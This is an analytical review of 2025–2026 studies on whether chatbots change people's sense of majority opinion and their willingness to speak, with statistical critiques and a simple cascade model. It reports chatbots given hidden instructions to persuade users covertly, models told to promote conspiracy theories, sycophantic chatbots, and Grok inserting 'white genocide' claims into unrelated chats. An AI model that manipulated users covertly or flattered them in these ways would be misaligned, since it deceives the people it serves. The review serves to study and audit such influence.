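People are more willing to practise talking to political opponents with a chatbot than with a person. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, asked 608 American partisans to choose between discussing immigration with the other side for three minutes and reflecting on their own death. The researchers adjusted the length of the reflection until each participant found the two options about equally unattractive. On average, the reflection lasted 9.65 minutes at that point when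 the partner was a real member of the opposing party, and 5.06 minutes when it was a chatbot playing a typical member.

In another of their experiments, 1,069 partisans talked to a chatbot for five minutes. Some discussed immigration with a chatbot that represented the other party, and the rest debated whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes, and had to do what they chose. Of those who had discussed immigration, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the rest. The odds ratio was 1.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.71, so the true effect could be very small. This is good evidence for rehearsal because participants had to act on their choice. But the researchers measured only that choice, not whether people would voice an unpopular opinion in the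 conversation.

Evidence that chatbot conversations can replace conversations with people comes from research on personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 Americans discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined taking the same problem to a friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26 SD) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (by 0.18 SD). Both effects are small. A difference of 0.26 SD means that about 60% of the sycophantic group would score above the neutral group's average, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect.

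The researchers then followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent about as much time with other people. They may still have stopped bringing up the problems they had discussed with the chatbot, which a measure of time spent with others can't show.

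It is unclear how far this applies to public issues. People can expect someone to misunderstand them without expecting that person to disagree. Anna may be sure that her sister supports the congestion charge and still dread explaining why she cares about it so much.

### What people say in the next discussion

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded what people actually said after talking with a chatbot. The 83 participants first discussed with the chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. It ran on the long-outdated GPT-3.5 and opposed whatever the participant said, reinforced it, or gave one argument on each side. Participants then spent about ten minutes discussing the same question by text with a person. They did not know that this person worked for the researchers and was following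 a script to disagree at first and gradually move toward consensus.

After the chat, 59% of participants who had talked to the opposing chatbot had changed their stated position, compared with 33% for the reinforcing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. The 33% figure is high, given that the reinforcing chatbot had agreed with everything participants said. Many participants probably held their positions loosely, and moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change.

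Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. After the opposing chatbot, 16 of 27 people changed position, compared with 9 of 29 after the balanced one. If one fewer person had changed position after the opposing chatbot, the result would not have been significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 53 percentage points. With groups this small, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more.

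The researchers also classified 502 exchanges from the discussions with the person. Participants agreed in 49% of exchanges after using the reinforcing chatbot, 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the opposing one. They openly disagreed in 11% to 14% of exchanges, whichever chatbot they had used, so the groups differed mainly in how often they agreed or gave an unclear answer. The statistical test assumed that the exchanges were independent, although each participant contributed about six. If each participant's answers were even modestly correlated (0.2), the difference between 49% and 31% would probably not meet the study's threshold for significance.

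The partner was arguing against the participants, so agreeing usually meant conceding a point, or at least being polite about it. If the reinforcing chatbot had given people the confidence to defend their views, they should have disagreed with the partner more often, and they didn't. This result therefore doesn't show that an agreeable chatbot makes people speak up. Song and colleagues suggest that participants picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner. Participants also had little opportunity to stay silent, since the discussion ended only when the two reached a consensus.

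In a group, people can leave the talking to others. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions*, ran two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people in the UK. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. At two, five and eight minutes, a bot asked whether the group had considered an argument that nobody had raised.

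Groups with the bot raised more distinct arguments, even without counting the bot's own messages. In the first experiment, they averaged 16.2, against 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, the average was 17.4 when the bot appeared as a moderator, 16.6 when it was labeled an AI moderator, and 15.4 without it. Labeling the bot as an AI made no significant difference.

Vuk and colleagues had also predicted, citing Asch and Noelle-Neumann, that hearing a missing view would encourage people who felt outnumbered, and that participation would become more even. Participation did not become more even, and in the second experiment, people in most of the groups with a bot rated the discussion as less representative. However, the experiments are a weak test of the theory, because participants had to contribute to be paid and nobody asked them whether they felt outnumbered. The extra arguments are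 also inconclusive, since people may have been voicing thoughts they had held back or repeating ones they had just learned.

### Private belief and public action

A chatbot can get people to act publicly without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) instructed AI models to persuade British adults to sign one of several real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, people had to enter their full name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with chats on a neutral topic.

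The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 versions of the chat in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, though with so few data points, a moderate relationship is still possible. Giving information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Attitudes shifted mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did.

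Like the people in Noelle-Neumann's theory, these existing supporters held a view without expressing it, but fear may not have been the reason. A signature goes to a campaign group, and supporting tree protection rarely damages friendships. None of the eight strategies centred on telling participants that others agreed with them, so a chatbot can apparently prompt public action without relying on claims that most people agree.

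Endorsing a conspiracy theory carries a more obvious social risk. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In the last, 1,272 people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. Before and after the chat, they wrote a mock social media post and rated how likely they would be to share it.

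After chats that argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Chats meant to promote the theory had much smaller effects, which the next table shows by model. GPT-5.2's numbers are negative because it usually argued against the theory despite its instructions.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief (0–100 scale) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
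| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 (not significant) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

With the first three models, people moved toward a belief that most of them were still unwilling to post. If this happens outside experiments, anyone who judges opinion by social media will underestimate how many people a chatbot has persuaded. By contrast, Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant shifted posts more than attitudes, but it suggested words as people wrote.

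Costello and colleagues suggest that people were more cautious about sharing something that might be false, partly because doing so can damage their reputation. If reputation is the reason, the result resembles the spiral of silence. But the researchers did not measure how participants expected readers to react or how many people participants thought believed the theory.

Ordinary caution could explain the result without any fear of other people. Someone whose belief has risen from 50 to 70 still has doubts, and may not want to pass on a claim that could be wrong even if nobody would blame her for it. Fear also can't have been overwhelming before the chat, because the share of people willing to post in the theory's favour fell by 23.9 points and so must have started at least that high. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having some participants post under their own names and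 others anonymously, since anonymity protects people's reputations without removing their doubts.

### Was perceived opinion the cause?

The experiments by Song, Vuk, Hackenburg, Costello, Ibrahim and their colleagues did not measure perceived majority opinion, so they can't show that such perceptions changed what people say. Lira Luttges and colleagues came closer, as did Kim and colleagues, by asking participants what they thought a political party's members believed. These are second-order beliefs, but about a party rather than the whole public.

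Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 500 partisans how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about green consumption, before and after a ten-minute chat with a chatbot playing such a person. On a five-point scale, the estimates moved 0.39 points closer to the truth. Democrats improved most because they had badly underestimated Republicans' support for green products at first. But everyone had the same kind of chat, so the study had no comparison group, and nobody had to choose whether to meet a real opponent. Participants in a different experiment, about immigration, did face that choice. They may have chosen the conversation because they had revised their idea of the other side, or because they had found that talking about immigration was bearable.

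In an experiment with partisan chatbots, Kim and colleagues measured both participants' beliefs about others and their willingness to talk. People who talked with a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them came to see that party as 11.3 points closer to their own position, on a 100-point scale, than people who talked with an agreeing chatbot from their own party. Their own positions barely moved, so a chat can change what someone thinks a group believes without changing that person's own attitude. Most of the effects on perceived positions had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

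Participants also rated how willing they would be to discuss politics in future with the group that the chatbot represented. Willingness was highest after a chat with a chatbot that represented their own party and agreed with them. Many people would rather talk to their own side anyway, so it is fairer to compare chatbots from the same party. On a five-point scale, willingness was lower when the chatbot disagreed than when it agreed, by 0.23 points for the participant's own party and 0.19 points for the other party. This supports the prediction that disagreement from a chatbot discourages people from talking, but every participant had a chat, so the difference could also mean that agreement encouraged them.

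Participants may have become less willing to talk to the party's members because they now expected more disagreement from the party, which would fit the spiral of silence. Or they may simply have wanted to avoid another unpleasant conversation, since their satisfaction was 0.80 points lower when a member of their own party disagreed and 0.43 points lower when an opponent did. The existing data could help separate these explanations. If perceived opinion matters, then among people who enjoyed the chat equally, those who came to see the party as further from their own position should be less willing to talk to its members.

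## How often would this happen in ordinary use, and could small effects add up?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot, so everyone in the persuasion group receives the message. In ordinary use, people ask chatbots about recipes, homework and code. A chatbot can affect someone's idea of what other residents think about a local congestion charge only if one of their conversations touches on the subject.

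### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot service with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks.

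The researchers paid participants to have at least ten chatbot conversations a week, on any topic. In the stealth group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Whenever a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, the chatbot was to slip in one or two sentences on its assigned side, at most once per conversation. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but during the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

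Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes toward the chatbot's side by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval: 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on the five-point answer scale. The single conversation with open persuasion shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. The researchers also treated answers about a $1,500 monthly payment as votes in a hypothetical referendum. Open persuasion would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. Covert persuasion would have shifted it by about one point, which could be due to chance.

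The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the service's home page. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned.

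Most other political topics would have come up even less often. The researchers chose basic income partly because everyday questions about money and work lead to it naturally. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

### Why more exposure did not bring more effect

The rarity of persuasive conversations only partly explains why the effect was small. Among people who received at least one argument for the chatbot's side, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 SD, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They also used the conversations from the first four weeks to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to argue its side. The top third later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

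The most likely reason is that a passing mention makes a weak argument. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per stealth conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation. The models could persuade people. In a separate test, a single conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with one of the service's two models and 0.82 SD with the other.

Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. People whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the previous 24 hours had moved by 0.099 SD, compared with 0.059 SD for those with an opening in the previous week. This is only weak evidence of fading, because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from everyone else. The comparison between thirds is roughly between two short mentions and one, so it doesn't show what effect twenty would have.

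The stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (0.12 SD) and slightly more intent on persuading them (0.13 SD) than the control group did. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each), although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The differences were much larger for the open conversation, at 1.28 SD for bias and 1.55 SD for persuasion. All participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice less.

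Two commentators had expected such a gap. Simon (2026) argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard. Linch (2026) judged in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI systems probably don't yet outperform professional persuaders outside the lab.

### What this means for perceived majorities

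The main experiment measured people's own attitudes, so it is mostly useful here for estimating how often users would encounter claims about what most people think. An AI system needs an opening in the conversation to make such a claim, just as it does to make an argument. However, the weak effect of each mention may not carry over, because a case for basic income takes some space, whereas "most Americans support it" is four words that a reader can absorb in passing.

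The 3.4% figure may not apply to ordinary use either. It reflects instructions to stay inconspicuous, whereas an ordinary chatbot that habitually writes "many people feel this way" could do so in conversations on almost any subject. How often chatbots do this is unknown.

A pilot on the same service included one question about other people's beliefs, which asked whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. In July 2026, before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid 4,423 participants to discuss social media with one of two randomly assigned versions of the chatbot. One version was instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other to give a balanced account. Participants with the one-sided version were less inclined to say that scientists agree, by 0.19 SD while the instructions were active and still by about 0.1 SD eight weeks later.

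This is a second-order belief, though about scientists instead of the public, and the shift lasted well beyond the conversation. But it doesn't show that participants learned what scientists think, because they may have projected their own new view onto scientists. Their belief that heavy social media use harms young people initially fell by almost the same amount (0.18 SD). The one-sided chatbot also had instructions to draw on research that found small or positive effects, and such research is evidence about scientific opinion as well as about social media.

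### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, during one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. That category includes academic research and help with government services, so Claude had little reason to mention public opinion in many of these conversations. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked whom or what to vote for in only 0.01%.

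The rates rise sharply near a vote. The table adds figures from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), which cover all the company's products, and from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Period | Elections or voting | Politics, broadly defined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 as a whole | Under 0.5% | Not given |
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | Just over 1% | Not given |
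| One week in September 2026 | 0.51% | 5.75% |
| Election Day, November 2026 | Over 5% | About 10% |

Estimates of how often people discuss politics with AI depend heavily on how politics is defined. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data for April and May 2026 by the newsletter Free Systems, used a narrower category and found that about half a percent of American conversations were about politics, the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May.

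The average member of the stealth group had about eight conversations a week. At the September rates, a person with that many conversations would touch on politics about once every two weeks and on elections about twice a year. These are averages, and some people discuss politics constantly while others never do.

Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Voters also have little idea what others think about these contests, so a remark about majority opinion could move their estimates more than it would in a presidential race.

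Surveys produce larger figures than counts of conversations because they count people, and one political question in a month is enough to make someone a user. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters conducted just after the British general election of July 2024. In that survey, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to research current affairs or political issues before the vote.

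A newer American figure is lower. In a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). That was 15% of chatbot users, and 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults said they used chatbots this way (Fingerlakes1.com, 2026, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*). The British question was broader, which probably explains much of the difference.

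Estimates from other surveys also vary widely with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 13% of American adults get news from chatbots. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April survey of 1,000 adults, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% do at least occasionally.

### Can small effects build up?

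Small effects could add up in one person through repeated cues, or across a population as people who fall silent cause others to do the same.

How much small effects add up for one person depends on how fast each cue wears off. In the social media pilot, about 58% of the overall effect on attitudes remained after three weeks. Suppose a cue lowers Anna's estimate of public support by one point, fades at that rate, and is followed by a fresh cue every three weeks. Her estimate would eventually settle about 2.4 points below where it started, because each new cue would then only replace what had faded. The weekly surveys in the main experiment showed no clear sign of build-up.

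Suppose a city has 1,000 people, of whom 550 oppose a policy and 450 support it, and everyone at first thinks their own side is the majority. Suppose also that 56% of people who feel they are in the majority speak up, compared with 28% of those who feel outnumbered. These rates roughly match how willing Reddit members said they were to post such views. At the start, 308 opponents and 252 supporters speak up, so supporters make up 45% of the voices, the same as their share of the population.

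If chatbots make a tenth of the supporters (45 people) feel outnumbered, about 13 of them stop speaking. That leaves 239 supporters and 308 opponents speaking, so supporters' share of those speaking falls from 45% to 43.7%.

The second round depends on how many other supporters notice the change and begin to feel outnumbered. In the next table, each percentage point of visible share lost makes another 2% of supporters feel outnumbered if the response is weak, and another 10% if it is strong.

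| Round | Weak response: supporters who feel outnumbered | Weak response: visible support | Strong response: supporters who feel outnumbered | Strong response: visible support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0% | 43.7% | 10.0% | 43.7% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 43.4% | 22.7% | 42.0% |
| 3 | 13.2% | 43.3% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 43.3% | 63.7% | 35.8% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 43.3% | 100% | 29.0% |

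The process has almost died out by the third round with the weak response. With the strong one, each round is larger than the last until all supporters feel outnumbered, and a side with 45% of the population supplies only 29% of the voices. Given this starting push, the process switches from fading to growing at a response of just under 6% per point.

That condition is hard to meet. Even if supporters' estimates followed the visible share exactly, each point lost would have to move 6% of supporters from feeling in the majority to feeling outnumbered. Their estimates would have to be packed into a band about 17 points wide. If the estimates instead follow a bell curve with an SD of 25 points, the spread assumed earlier for guesses about others, no one-point band holds more than about 1.6% of supporters. Visible support would then settle at around 43.4%.

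The assumed speaking rates also favor the theory. The average correlation in the spiral of silence literature corresponds to speaking rates of 55% and 45%, which would lower visible support only to 44.5% in the first round.

The initial push is probably too large as well. Only 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information, so even if every such user on the smaller side felt outnumbered afterward, they would make up less than a tenth of that side. If one in ten of those users felt outnumbered, visible support would fall from 45% to 44.9%. However, chatbots could reach more people through conversations unrelated to elections.

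Chatbots could also have the opposite effect. Suppose all the supporters already feel outnumbered, and agreeable chatbots convince a tenth of them that most people are on their side. This false belief would raise visible support from 29% to 31%, closer to the true level.

### A few systems and a billion users

A small share of a very large total can still be a lot of people. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* describes how Facebook executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people replied that a service with billions of users could still affect elections. Similarly, 8% of American adults is about 20 million people.

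Whether chatbots share the same errors may matter more than how large those errors are. Suppose a thousand newspapers with equal readership each misjudge public support for a policy by about 10 points, independently, some too high and some too low. The errors mostly cancel, leaving an average error across all readers of only about 0.3 points. If those readers instead ask chatbots that all make the same 10-point error, the average error stays at 10 points. There is some basis for this worry, since models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes about what Americans find acceptable.

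The shared error affects perceptions only if it reaches people and convinces them. If 8% of adults get the mistaken figure and each moves a quarter of the way toward it, the public's average estimate shifts by 0.2 points. That is negligible on most issues, but when an issue is split almost evenly, even a small shift can change which side some people think is larger. The error would also vary more between users if chatbots adapted their answers to each person, as sycophantic ones do.

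A company could make its chatbot mention a topic far more often than the stealth chatbot did, but people would probably notice. Velez and colleagues cite Grok, which in May 2025 began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They also point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly. This should also work for claims about majority opinion, which auditors could compare with polls.

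The main reply to the argument from scale is that chatbot users have other sources. In the British survey, 54% of voters had used television for political information in the previous four weeks and 36% had used social media, compared with 9% who named chatbots as a source. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 registered American voters, in which 68% expected to learn about candidates from news articles and 15% planned to get political information from chatbots. Mediaite's *Overhyped?* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 1% of Americans said they went first to a chatbot when news broke, while 36% went first to a news organisation they preferred.

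People with access to other sources may still believe a chatbot when it contradicts them. Among Americans who used chatbots for election information, 71% used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, and these people may treat the chatbot's answer as final.

The effect of chatbots also depends on what people would have done without them. Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 British residents research political topics with either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by nearly the same amount, and their own political views changed similarly. In another study of 1,711 people, instructing the chatbot to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference. If chatbots mostly replace searches, the change in what people believe may be small, although neither study measured what participants thought the public believed.

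The distinction between chatbots and search engines is becoming less clear, however. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, many more voters are likely to see AI-written election information in the summaries above search results than in a chatbot. Someone who uses a search engine to check a chatbot's claim about public opinion may therefore be reading an answer from another, similar model.
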